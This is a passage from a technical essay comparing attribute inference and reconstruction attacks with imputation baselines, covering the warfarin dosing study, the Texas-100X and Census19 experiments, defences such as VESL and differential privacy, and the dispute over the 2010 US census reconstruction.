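They then worked out this advantage for the warfarin attack in a simplified case. There are two equally common genotypes, and changing from one to the other moves the model's predicted dose by τ, which they call the influence of the attribute. The model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_S on training patients and σ_D on everyone else. A model that overfits has a larger σ_D than σ_S. In this case

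advantage = Φ(τ/2σ_S) − Φ(τ/2σ_D)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If errors are 10% larger on new patients and τ is twice σ_S, the attack is right 84.1% of the time on members and 81.8% on non-members. The advantage is only 2.3 points, even though the attacker does more than 30 points better than a coin toss on everybody. A gap as small as the one in the warfarin study is therefore about what mild overfitting would produce.

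The attribute advantage is zero if the model doesn't overfit or if the attribute has no influence on the dose. It also falls back towards zero when the influence is very large, because the attacker is then right about nearly everyone. A model that let anyone infer every patient's genotype perfectly, whether or not the patient was in the study, would have no attribute advantage. Whether this is a flaw in the measure depends on whether population inference counts as a privacy violation.

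Yeom and colleagues also proved that attribute advantage can be turned into membership advantage of the same size. The attacker guesses the genotype, checks it against the true one and answers "member" if they match. For the warfarin model, a three-point gap would let an attacker who already has the full record correctly tell members from non-members 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

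They also proved that differential privacy limits membership advantage, and therefore attribute advantage, to e^ε − 1. Guaranteeing a gap of three points or less this way would require an epsilon of about 0.03. At an epsilon of 1, the limit is more than 100 points, so it rules out nothing. The disappearance of the gap at that setting is therefore an experimental result and doesn't follow from this bound.

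Yeom and colleagues ran the warfarin attack on models that overfitted to different degrees, using 4,819 patients from the same consortium, and found that the advantage grew with the overfitting. A different attack did even better by trying each genotype and using membership inference to see which completed record looked like a training record. The three points in the original study come from one attack on one mildly overfitted regression, so another model trained on the same patients could leak more.

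### Is population inference a privacy violation?

The 22-point and three-point figures correspond to two privacy goals older than the warfarin study. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. By that standard, all 22 points count as a privacy failure. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal, and proposed instead that taking part in a database should not substantially increase a person's risk. Differential privacy is based on this second goal, under which only the three points matter.

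Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, defended the narrower goal in a 2016 blog post. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists it just after the warfarin study, as a response to inference attacks on machine learning, and Jayaraman and Evans cite it for the view that learning about a population is science and not a breach of privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), a letter from ten researchers about a census dispute, states this view most fully. Its example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that he has a raised risk of it, but scientists established the link before he was born. The researchers argue that if this inference violated his privacy, all of science would be a privacy attack. They add that the prediction isn't really about him, since it changes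 if the input changes from "smoker" to "non-smoker".

The warfarin attack mostly fits this description. Given a different dose, it will usually return a different genotype, whoever the patient is. The three-point gap doesn't fit, because it depends on whose records were in the training data.

Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, give a more practical reason for the narrow definition. If researchers can discover that a family is prone to a genetic condition by studying some of its members, a relative can't prevent this by staying out of the study. The paper therefore uses "privacy" to refer only to what a release discloses about an individual.

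Graham Cormode had already challenged this distinction in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010). He built classifiers from differentially private data and found they could still infer people's private attributes accurately. Jayaraman and Evans report his view that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about an individual more accurate, even if that individual's record was never used. An insurer that refused Mr S cover would harm him just as much whether or not he had taken part in a study.

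Genetic data make the boundary between the two views less clear. Francis and Wagner exempt people outside a dataset only if they are independent of the people in it, and a patient's brother is not independent of the patient. Changes in the brother's record may affect what an attacker can infer about the patient, so leaving out the patient's own record would not give a clean baseline.

Bun and colleagues are right that a defence cannot block general knowledge without blocking research, and that no one can opt out of such knowledge. Cormode is also right that a person whose genotype an attacker guesses has no reason to care how the attacker did it. But counting population inference as a privacy harm doesn't add much to the criticism of the warfarin model. Researchers had published more than 50 papers on genetic dosing by early 2013, so an attacker could have learned the link between VKORC1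 and dose elsewhere. Fairly little of the 19 points of population inference is likely to have depended on this model.

### What follows for a defence that spoils the model

On Bun and colleagues' view, the private regression at an epsilon of 1 improved privacy by about three points, while raising patients' risk of stroke and death. The other 14 points reflected scientific knowledge lost from the model. A developer should then look for the way to close the three-point gap that least harms patients, which might be training on more patients or penalising large coefficients more heavily. Fredrikson and colleagues did not compare their private models with such alternatives at equal dosing accuracy, so their experiment can't show whether differential privacy was a good way to close the gap.

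On Cormode's view, all 17 points count, because patients are better off when an attacker guesses their genotype correctly 41% of the time instead of 58%. But the developer got most of that protection by removing useful knowledge from the model, so the fair comparison is with other ways of withholding that knowledge. The fixed 10 mg dose uses none of it, and the simulated patients did better on that dose than on the private model. Adding noise to one model also stops protecting patients once another research group publishes an accurate one.

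In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Matt Fredrikson said the ideal would be to make genotypes much harder to guess without increasing the risk to patients' health. With a dosing formula that anyone can use, the two aims mostly conflict, because the attack works by inverting the same relationship that makes the doses accurate. For cases like this, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest strictly controlling access to the model. The attack needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital would have to limit who can query the model, not just hide the formula's coefficients.

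## Attribute inference compared with guessing from outside data

An attacker who knew a warfarin patient's race, age and weight could guess better than the 36% baseline without using the dosing model. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing value from known values. Survey researchers have imputed missing answers since the 1970s, and the US census fills some gaps by copying from a nearby record.

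Jayaraman and Evans found that published attribute inference attacks revealed very little more than imputation when the attacker had plenty of outside data. Their new attack, which uses the model's internals, revealed much more than imputation when outside data was scarce, and neither of the two defences they tried stopped it.

### From imputation to attack

Let v be the attributes the attacker knows about a person and t the unknown one. The imputer guesses the value of t that is most probable given v:

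guess = the t that maximises Pr[t | v]

Jayaraman and Evans estimated the probability of each possible value of a record's unknown attribute by training a neural network on records from the same population as the model's training data but not in it. The network doesn't use the model, so its accuracy is a baseline for how well an attacker could guess the attribute without access to the model.

An attribute inference attack starts from the same v and adds the model. The attacker also knows the person's true outcome, such as the operation a patient had. As in the warfarin attack, the attacker tries each possible value of t, but scores it by the model's confidence in the true outcome, V(t). The simplest attack picks the value with the highest V(t). The weighted attack multiplies this by the imputer's estimate:

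guess = the t that maximises Pr[t | v] × V(t)

If the model's confidence doesn't depend on t, the weighted attack gives the same answers as imputation. Any difference between their answers therefore comes from the model.

The Yeom attack runs a membership test on each completed record and picks the most common value among those that pass. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the (in)feasibility of attribute inference attacks on machine learning models* that this tends to fail because the completed records differ in only one attribute, and membership tests can't distinguish a real training record from a close neighbour. CSMIA (Mehnaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's predicted outcomes instead. If only one value of t leads the model to the true outcome, the attacker guesses that value. If several do, the attacker guesses the one for which the model's confidence is highest,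 and if none do, the one for which it is lowest.

Jayaraman and Evans ran these attacks on neural networks, each trained on 50,000 records from one of two datasets. Census19 holds US census records from 2019, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000. Texas-100X holds 925,128 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 operations a patient had. The table gives the share of people whose attribute each method guessed correctly.

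| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Model confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model confidence weighted by imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

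When inferring race, the Yeom attack does worse than always guessing the most common race. An attack that uses model confidence alone is right for 6% of people, while picking at random among the seven race categories would be right for about 14%. The weighted attack is right for 83% of people, but imputation is right for 82% without using the model. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that these attacks mostly succeed through imputation.

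That summary holds for three of the four columns. The exception is gender in Census19, where the weighted attack beats imputation by five points and the unweighted attack beats it by four. Some of this gap may arise because the attacker knows the outcome, the person's income bracket, which is a clue to gender even without a model. The imputation formula uses only the known attributes, so an imputer that also had the income bracket would be a fairer baseline.

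### The hundred most confident guesses

Accuracy is a poor measure of attribute inference attacks. Imputation predicts ethnicity in Texas-100X correctly 72% of the time, but labelling every patient non-Hispanic is also correct 72% of the time and identifies no Hispanic patients.

Jayaraman and Evans therefore switched to measuring precision on each attack's 100 most confident guesses, out of 10,000 candidates from the training data. The sensitive value was Hispanic in Texas-100X and Asian in Census19. Random picks would be correct 28% of the time in Texas-100X and 6% of the time in Census19.

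This score covers only 1% of the candidates. At a precision of 62%, the attacker has found 62 of roughly 2,800 Hispanic patients, and the score alone doesn't show how quickly precision drops further down the list. Francis and Wagner want evaluators to combine precision with recall, which they define as the share of targets the attacker guesses about. In more than a quarter of their test attacks on anonymised data, their combined measure showed a risk where an older accuracy-only method showed none.

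On the new score, model confidence alone did no better than random picks. Jayaraman and Evans also trained a decision tree to combine the model's confidence with the imputer's. For Texas-100X, the tree relied almost entirely on the imputer's confidence.

Their own attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can watch its neurons (the small units whose activity the network combines into a prediction). For Texas-100X it works like this:

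1. Take some outside records whose ethnicity is known, mark all of them as Hispanic and run them through the model.
2. Find the ten neurons whose activity best separates the people who really are Hispanic from those who aren't.
3. Mark each target as Hispanic, run the record through the model and average the activity of those ten neurons, giving more weight to the better ones.
4. Rank the targets by this average.

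Every record is marked as Hispanic when it enters the model, so any difference in neuron activity between records must come from the other attributes. The neuron attack is therefore also a kind of imputation. It uses combinations of attributes that the model learned from its 50,000 training records and that an attacker with few records couldn't learn alone.

### How much outside data the attacker has

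Jayaraman and Evans gave the attacker 5,000, 500 or 50 outside records and measured precision on the top 100.

| Dataset and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X: imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Texas-100X: model confidence and imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Texas-100X: neurons alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| Texas-100X: neurons and imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |
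| Census19: imputation | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Census19: neurons alone | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| Census19: neurons and imputation | 87% | 85% | 73% |

With 5,000 outside records, the attacker gains no measurable advantage from access to the model. The combined attack's two-point lead in Texas-100X is well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation does worse than random picks, while the combined attack is right about half the time. The neuron attack needs very little outside data because the attacker only has to choose and weight ten neurons.

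Outside data can also come from the wrong population. When the attacker had 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where Hispanic patients are less common, imputation dropped from 62% to 44%, while the neuron attack still scored 49%. Jayaraman's plain-language summary, *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, limits the warning about this leak to cases where the population's statistics are private.

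The Census19 figures are a reason for caution about the size of these gaps. Imputation scored 55% with 50 records but only 25% with 500. More data from the same population shouldn't make imputation worse, so the neural network probably trained badly on the 500 records. A simpler imputer might have done much better with the same records, which would shrink the attack's 57-point lead.

Some people whom the model exposes also don't show up in averages over the top 100. In Texas-100X, even when the attacker had 5,000 outside records, about 76 of the 10,000 candidates had a low score from the imputer and a very high one from the neuron attack. About 39 of them were Hispanic, and an attacker without the model would have taken them for non-Hispanic. But the rest weren't Hispanic, so an attacker who labelled all 76 as Hispanic would be wrong about almost half of them.

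### Two defences that didn't stop the neuron attack

Jayaraman and Evans first removed those exposed Hispanic patients from the Texas training data, about 39 per run, and retrained the model. Precision on the top 100 rose or fell by a few points with no pattern. Of the 39 patients, about 23 were still exposed, although the new model wasn't trained on their records. Another 11 people became exposed.

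In effect, this test turns members into non-members and attacks them again. The 23 were exposed because of what the model had learned from other people. The other 16 may have been exposed because their own records leaked, or they may have dropped out because retraining changes which people stand out. Retraining with nobody removed would show how much of this change to expect.

The second defence was differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. The table sets each model's accuracy beside the precision of the neuron attack.

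| | Texas-100X, no defence | Texas-100X, private | Census19, no defence | Census19, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 61% | 30% | 88% | 86% |
| Test accuracy | 46% | 30% | 86% | 86% |
| Attack precision, 5,000 outside records | 49% | 49% | 85% | 88% |
| Attack precision, 500 outside records | 52% | 48% | 82% | 85% |
| Attack precision, 50 outside records | 47% | 46% | 67% | 76% |

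The Texas model lost about a third of its test accuracy, but the attack's success barely changed. In the label inference results, by contrast, the attack's score fell with the model's accuracy, because the attacker's guess was the model's own prediction. The attribute inference attacker only needs a few neurons that respond to attributes common among Hispanic patients, and a network can keep those while getting much worse at telling 100 operations apart.

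Differential privacy worked as intended, closing the 15-point gap between training and test accuracy in Texas-100X, so an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is right would gain nothing. The neuron attack was also about equally precise on people outside the training data, at 48% against 49% in Texas-100X and 89% against 88% in Census19. It still worked because it exploits patterns that thousands of records share, and differential privacy hides only what depends on a single record. In Census19, the average correlation between the ten chosen neurons and race even rose from 0.29 to 0.38, which Jayaraman and Evans suggest may be an accidental effect of the noise.

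The attack's measured advantage on the private Texas model also depends strongly on the reference. It is one point relative to people outside the training data, 22 points relative to an imputer with 50 records, and minus 13 points relative to an imputer with 5,000 records.

### Which imputer is the fair rival?

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object that real attackers never have outside data that match a private dataset so well. They distinguish ideal imputation, where the outside data match the training data even within small groups, from practical imputation, where they don't. They think an attack should have to beat practical imputation, and that ideal imputation is a benchmark for judging how much the model leaks. Mehnaz also led the work that introduced CSMIA, an attack that did badly in the earlier comparison.

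In a test on Adult, a standard set of census records, CSMIA correctly guessed whether people were married 70.0% of the time. LOMIA, a companion attack that needs only the model's predicted class, got 70.6% right. LOMIA finds the people for whom only one marital status makes the model predict the true outcome, assumes that status is correct, and trains a classifier on those cases to guess the rest. Neither attack uses outside records.

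About half the people in the training data were married. When the split in the outside data was 10/90 or 20/80, imputation did worse than both attacks, whether it had 100 records or 5,000. It beat them only when the split was close to that of the training data.

This test somewhat understates what imputation can do, because national marriage rates are public and an attacker who knew the outside sample was lopsided could easily reweight it. In a second test, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz gave the imputer outside data with the right overall correlation between marriage and income, but with the same correlation in every occupation. In the real data, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.55 across occupations. CSMIA and LOMIA then beat practical imputation in the three most exposed occupations, while ideal imputation roughly matched them in two of the three. This test is more convincing because an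 attacker is much less likely to know how marriage and income are correlated among, for example, farm workers in one company's customer file.

Francis and Wagner take the opposite view. Their baseline uses all the original data except the target's record. They don't intend it to model what an attacker knows, because they consider that impossible to establish. By this standard, the comparisons with 50 and 500 records are irrelevant.

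A defence passes more easily when the attack is compared with a stronger imputer. The Texas-100X model passes with no defence when the imputer has 5,000 outside records, but fails even with differential privacy when it has 50. A developer who reports only one imputer can therefore choose the result. It seems better to report results for several amounts of outside data, as Jayaraman and Evans did, together with the attack's success on non-members, which doesn't depend on assumptions about what data the attacker has.

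Researchers have since studied the same problem in released tables. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that rebuild hidden columns from synthetic data, treats attribute inference and imputation as one task and observes that "every better imputer is a better attack". *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which attacks synthetic data without access to the model that generated it, subtracts the score of a baseline trained on separate records. *DeSIA* (2025), which studies attacks on published totals, replaces everyone's sensitive value with a random one before the release, so outside knowledge is useless and the baseline is chance. This also destroys the real correlations, so the test can't measure what an attacker would learn from them.

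### Groups that the average hides

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz also object to averaging attack success over everyone. A model that predicts income learns how strongly marriage is linked to income, and the link is much stronger in some groups than in others. An attacker who can find the groups with a strong link can target only them.

An attacker can choose which groups to target without outside data. The attacker runs each person through the model twice, once as married and once as single, and records the two confidence scores. Within each group, the attacker plots these pairs and fits one line through the high earners and another through the low earners. If marriage matters a lot to the model's predictions in that group, the lines point in different directions. The attacker ranks groups by the angle between the lines and attacks those with the widest angles.

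The table gives attack accuracy on everyone and on the group that each attacker picked as most exposed. The attackers chose this group by occupation in Adult and by state in Census19.

| Method | Adult, everyone | Adult, chosen 10% | Census19, everyone | Census19, chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMIA | 70.6% | 81.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |
| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | 81.5% | 65.4% | 66.9% |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | 65.2% | 63.0% | 64.3% |

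Ideal imputation beats LOMIA across everyone in both Adult and Census19. In the chosen groups, LOMIA ties with ideal imputation in Adult and beats it in Census19. The Census19 result is partly due to the design, because Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz sampled the records so that the correlation strengthened in even steps from zero in one state to −0.50 in another. They left Adult as it was. When the attacker narrowed the Adult group further by combining occupation with type of work, race and sex, LOMIA reached 86.8%, against 77.9% for ideal imputation. In Texas-100X, where they had also set the correlations, LOMIA was right about everyone in the most exposed 1%, a very small group.

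An average of 70% doesn't show these large differences. But exposure here follows from a pattern in the group, so a person in the same occupation who wasn't in the training data would probably be exposed too. An attack on non-members from the same groups could test this, which a comparison with imputation can't do.

Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia in Census19, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz found no relationship between how well the model predicted income in a state and how well the attacks worked there. A defence that makes the model equally accurate for every group therefore may not protect them equally. Their defence instead samples each group's records so that marriage and income are only as strongly correlated as in the least exposed group, then trains the model on those samples. With this defence, CSMIA's accuracy in the most exposed Census19 state fell from 73.8% to 62.9%,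 while the model's test accuracy rose slightly, from 73.2% to 74.0%.

### VESL: pushing attacks down to imputation

*Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual people rather than groups. It counts a record as exposed when its neighbours, people with the same outcome and similar known attributes, share its sensitive value more often than people in the dataset as a whole. For example, a married man is exposed if 80% of his neighbours are married but only half the dataset is.

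This rule uses only the training data, with no model or attack, yet in Census19 it was right 98.5% of the time about which people LOMIA would guess correctly. They also tested whether neighbours cause the exposure. For each of 100 random people, they changed the neighbourhood to an even mix of married and single people and trained a new model. CSMIA then guessed 51 of the 100 correctly and LOMIA 49, about what random guessing would achieve.

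VESL, their defence, breaks up these neighbourhoods. For each sensitive value, the developer balances the exposed and unexposed records by repeating records from the smaller set. The developer then splits the balanced data into five parts, trains a model on each and averages the five into one. Repeating this with five different splits gives five averaged models. One version takes a vote of the five models on each answer, and the other picks one of them at random.

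The stated aim is to bring attacks down to the level of imputation, since an attacker could do that well without the model.

| | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMIA accuracy, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| LOMIA accuracy, VESL with voting | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Imputation accuracy | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Test accuracy, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Test accuracy, VESL with voting | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
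| Test accuracy, VESL with random choice | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Test accuracy, sensitive attribute left out | 78.5% | 82.0% | 76.6% |

VESL meets its target on all three datasets, but the attacks were already close to that target without a defence. LOMIA beat imputation by only 1.4 to 4.3 points, and on Texas-100X CSMIA was slightly below imputation. Removing that margin lowered test accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points with the voting version and by up to 6.9 points with the random version.

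The 35.1% attack accuracy for Census19 is not the best result in the table, though it looks like it. Marital status has two values here, so an attacker who is wrong 65% of the time can reverse every guess and be right 65% of the time. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues make this correction and get 64.9%, just under imputation's 65.8%. The defence therefore reduced LOMIA's accuracy by about five points, not 35. The balancing seems to have overshot, so that the model learned the link between marriage and income backwards. A sensible adaptive attack to try would combine the reversed guesses with imputation, which might do better than imputation alone.

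They compared VESL with a defence that penalises the model for any statistical link between its predictions and the sensitive value of exposed people. That defence pushed both attacks to about 50%, which would suggest perfect protection if test accuracy had not also been only 50.3% on both Census19 and Texas-100X. Each outcome applies to half the people in these datasets, so the models had learned almost nothing. VESL's loss of accuracy is small by comparison.

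Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the training data is a harder baseline for VESL to beat. CSMIA and LOMIA both change that attribute and observe how the model's output changes, so neither attack can work without it. Omitting the attribute also reduced accuracy less than VESL did on every dataset, and the difference from the voting version was 0.5 to 2.8 points.

Kabir, Sultana and colleagues reply that developers can't always remove a sensitive attribute, and that a VESL model still learns from it. Their evidence that it does is mixed. They report that marital status remains one of the more influential attributes in Adult, but their influence scores with and without VESL are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying mistake. In Census19, changing marital status moved the random version's confidence by less than 0.001 for about 60% of people, so the model hardly uses it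 for most of them.

Neither option clearly protects against the neuron attack. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues assume that attackers can only query the model, which is reasonable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. If the model's parameters became public, an attacker could look for neurons that track marriage through age, sex and working hours, which would still be in the training data.

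## The 2010 US census: reconstruction compared with simple guesses

Researchers also disagreed about how much an attacker could have guessed without the published US census data. The Census Bureau releases tables instead of a model, so utility here means the accuracy of the published statistics. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which are small areas bounded by features such as roads and streams. Some blocks have one resident. In 2019 John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, reported that an attacker could rebuild individual records from these tables. The Bureau cited this result to justify adding differentially private noise to its 2020 tables. Critics objected that simple guesses did about as well as the attack.

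### Rebuilding records from tables

The Bureau had protected the 2010 data mainly by swapping a small fraction of households with similar households nearby before producing any tables. It kept the swapped file confidential. When it published individual records, it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It did not apply such limits to the tables because it assumed that totals reveal little about individuals.

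*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack in full. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that the resident was White, another that the resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic, so the three tables give a complete record.

Reconstructing larger blocks requires software. Each published count becomes an equation that sets the number of records with certain features equal to that count, and a solver searches for a list of records that satisfies every equation. Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables. Two of these give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age bands in every block, so the rebuilt records always match the swapped file on block, sex and age band. They can be wrong only on race, ethnicity and exact age within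 a band.

About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a real census record on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues report a match rate of 91.9% when age bands are used instead of exact ages.

To re-identify people, the Bureau linked the rebuilt records to commercial marketing databases, which held names, addresses, sexes and birth dates but no self-reported race. For each rebuilt record, it looked for a named person with the same block, sex and age, attached the rebuilt race and ethnicity to that name, and checked the result against the confidential census. In the early results, 45% of the rebuilt records matched a commercial record, and the Bureau confirmed 38% of those matches, or 17% of the population (about 52 million people). When the simulated attacker used the Bureau's own names, addresses and ages, the share of the population re-identified rose to 58%.

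### Random people and majority races

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) pointed out that nobody had checked how many matches would occur by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks using the national distributions of age, sex and block size. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of age and sex, looked for each one in every block, and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46% match rate.

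They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, but chance matches are more likely in large ones. In a block of about 250 people, a random combination of age and sex matches at least one resident roughly 76% of the time.

However, Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation overstates how often random guesses match. One 40-year-old woman in a simulated block can match any number of guesses, whereas the Bureau's procedure lets each real person match only one rebuilt record. The comparison also depends on exact age, which the block tables mostly don't give. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws got age and sex right 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's attack got age, sex, race and ethnicity right just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper correctly reply that guessing a year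 within a five-year band would succeed 20% of the time, but the attacker must already have the right band, sex and race to reach that rate.

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Paul Francis (2022) tested an even simpler rule, which assumes that everyone in a block has the block's most common race and ethnicity. He applied it to a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau had added its new noise, and checked his guesses against the original tables.

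| | Bureau's attack | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Address, age and sex | Address |
| Tables attacked | 2010 tables, swapped | 2010 tables with the new noise |
| Broadest result | 75% precision for 85% of people | 75% precision for 98% of people |
| Most precise result | 97% precision for 1.5% of people | About 100% precision for 11% of people |

This version of the Bureau's attack has the best possible starting data, the Bureau's own names, addresses and ages. The majority rule still did better, and it worked almost equally well with and without the noise. Francis argues that either guessing someone's race this way is a privacy violation that the new noise fails to prevent, or it isn't a violation and the Bureau measured its own attack wrongly. He prefers the second reading because a Bureau handbook describes a very similar guess as acceptable. In the handbook,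 Alice guesses that Bob in Montana is White because 89.4% of people there are. Francis accepts that a real threat may exist, but thinks the Bureau hadn't shown one.

The majority rule is close to a non-member baseline, because in all but the smallest blocks the most common race rarely depends on one person's answer. It is not model-blind, because the attacker reads the block's racial make-up from the release.

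Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argued that a practically infinite number of record lists fit the same tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Unless most of the lists agree, a list that happens to match some real people proves little.

### People who differ from their neighbours

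The Bureau's revised analysis confirms much of this criticism. With the Bureau's own names and ages, the reconstructed records gave the right race and ethnicity for 77.9% of all people, compared with 76.6% for the majority rule. With the commercial databases, the majority rule did better, at 45.9% compared with 41.2%.

Abowd and colleagues argue that these averages hide the people at risk. They count an inference as a leak only if an attacker could not have made it with the person's record missing from the tables. Running that test exactly would mean removing one person, swapping and counting again, rebuilding the records, and repeating this for every resident. They judged that impossible, so they approximated it by setting aside everyone who had their block's most common race and ethnicity, since an attacker could guess those from the neighbours.

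They also answered Muralidhar by using a solver to find, for each block, how far two record lists could differ while both fitting the tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fits when ages are grouped into bands. Across the country, no more than 20.1% of records could differ between two lists that fit. An attacker can repeat this calculation with public tables to find out which blocks have only one solution.

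Within those blocks, Abowd and colleagues looked at people who differed from the block's majority and were each the only person of their sex and age band there. With the commercial data, this group contained 908,000 people, or 0.3% of the population.

| Precision in guessing race and ethnicity | Commercial data | Bureau's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Majority rule | 3.3% | 2.5% |
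| Random guess in proportion to the block's races | 20.9% | 20.2% |

If one of these people had not answered the census, the tables would show nobody of that sex and age band in the block, and the attacker would have no rebuilt record to link. Nearly all of the attack's success on this group therefore comes from record-specific leakage.

The majority rule is bound to fail here because Abowd and colleagues picked people for whom it is wrong. The proportional guess is the more useful comparison, and the attack still does far better, at 95% against 21%. Using surnames might narrow the gap, since a surname can suggest someone's ethnicity and neither the attack nor the guesses used names.

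The commercial figure also depends on a filter that no attacker could apply. Abowd and colleagues kept only the people whom the commercial data placed in the right block, about 106 million of 287 million records. Someone relying on those databases would often attach a race to a person who had moved away, and would be wrong more than 5% of the time. This matters less for an attacker who already knows a neighbour's age and address, and the right-hand column describes that attacker better. According to the abstract, an attacker can correctly infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy, but that number is the size of the exposed group when the Bureau's own data are used. The attack made a guess for 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those guesses were correct.

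Researchers also disagree about how much harm the reconstruction could cause. Ruggles and Van Riper consider the census answers not very sensitive, and note that voter or property records often reveal them. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an example, and that other tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an older person living alone. Their claim about other tables is a reasonable extrapolation, but they did not reconstruct those details.

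### Ranking the rebuilt records

An attacker can also gain confidence in a record without proving that only one solution exists. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) start with a random list of records and adjust it until its totals match the published ones. They repeat this 100 times from different starting points and rank records by how often they appear. If the runs behave like random draws from all the datasets that fit the tables, a record that keeps appearing is more likely to be real. They have not proved that the runs behave this way and rely on experiments instead.

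They tested the method on one census tract (an area of a few thousand people) from each state, and on 300 blocks. The real records are secret, so they treated artificial records released by the Bureau as the truth. They compared the method with guesses sampled from the records of the whole nation, the state, the county and, for blocks, the tract. For the strictest baseline, they split an area's own records in half at random, attacked one half and used the other as the guess.

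Starting from random records, the attack beat every baseline except the split-half one. It also beat the split-half baseline when it started from that baseline's own records. This is a fair test because an attacker with good local data would use them. The advantage therefore comes from the published totals and not just from knowing the area. When Dick and colleagues ignored the block and checked only whether a record existed in the tract, over 90% of the top-ranked records were real, down to a rank equal to half the number of distinct records in the tract.

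An attacker can't tell from the ranking how likely a given record is to be right. A match also shows only that someone with those characteristics lives in the area, and several people may often share the records that appear in most runs. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which the ranking could not guide either re-identification or attribute inference. Dick and colleagues show that the tables leak information about which records exist, but the Bureau's 95% figure is better evidence of danger to a particular person.

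### What the 2020 noise changed

Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 noise to the 2010 data and ran their attack again. They also tried swapping 5% and 50% of all homes. The precision column below covers the exposed group in the commercial data.

| Protection | Rebuilt records that match the census, age in bands | Precision on the exposed group | Accuracy of the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 swapping | 91.9% | 95.4% | The 2010 standard |
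| 5% swapping | 91.1% | 98.2% | Similar to 2010 |
| 50% swapping | 62.6% | 76.4% | Far worse than with the noise on most statistics |
| 2020 noise | 36.6% | 21.7% | Tuned by the Bureau for uses such as redistricting |

With the noise, the attack is no better than a proportional guess. The 50% swap is worse than the noise on both privacy and accuracy, and this comparison is more convincing than the fall from 95.4% to 21.7% alone. But the test swaps didn't concentrate on small blocks as the 2010 swaps had, and a better-designed swap might have done better. Suppression, which withholds small counts, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables.

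The noise also makes the data less accurate, however. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, studied test versions of the 2010 data with epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5. Voting precinct populations were off by an average of 1.0%, or 18 people, at an epsilon of 12.2, and by 1.9% at 4.5. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people in the test data, and uniform ones tended to gain them. Kenny and colleagues attribute this partly to the Bureau's later adjustments to the noisy counts, which gave priority to accuracy for the largest racial group in each area.

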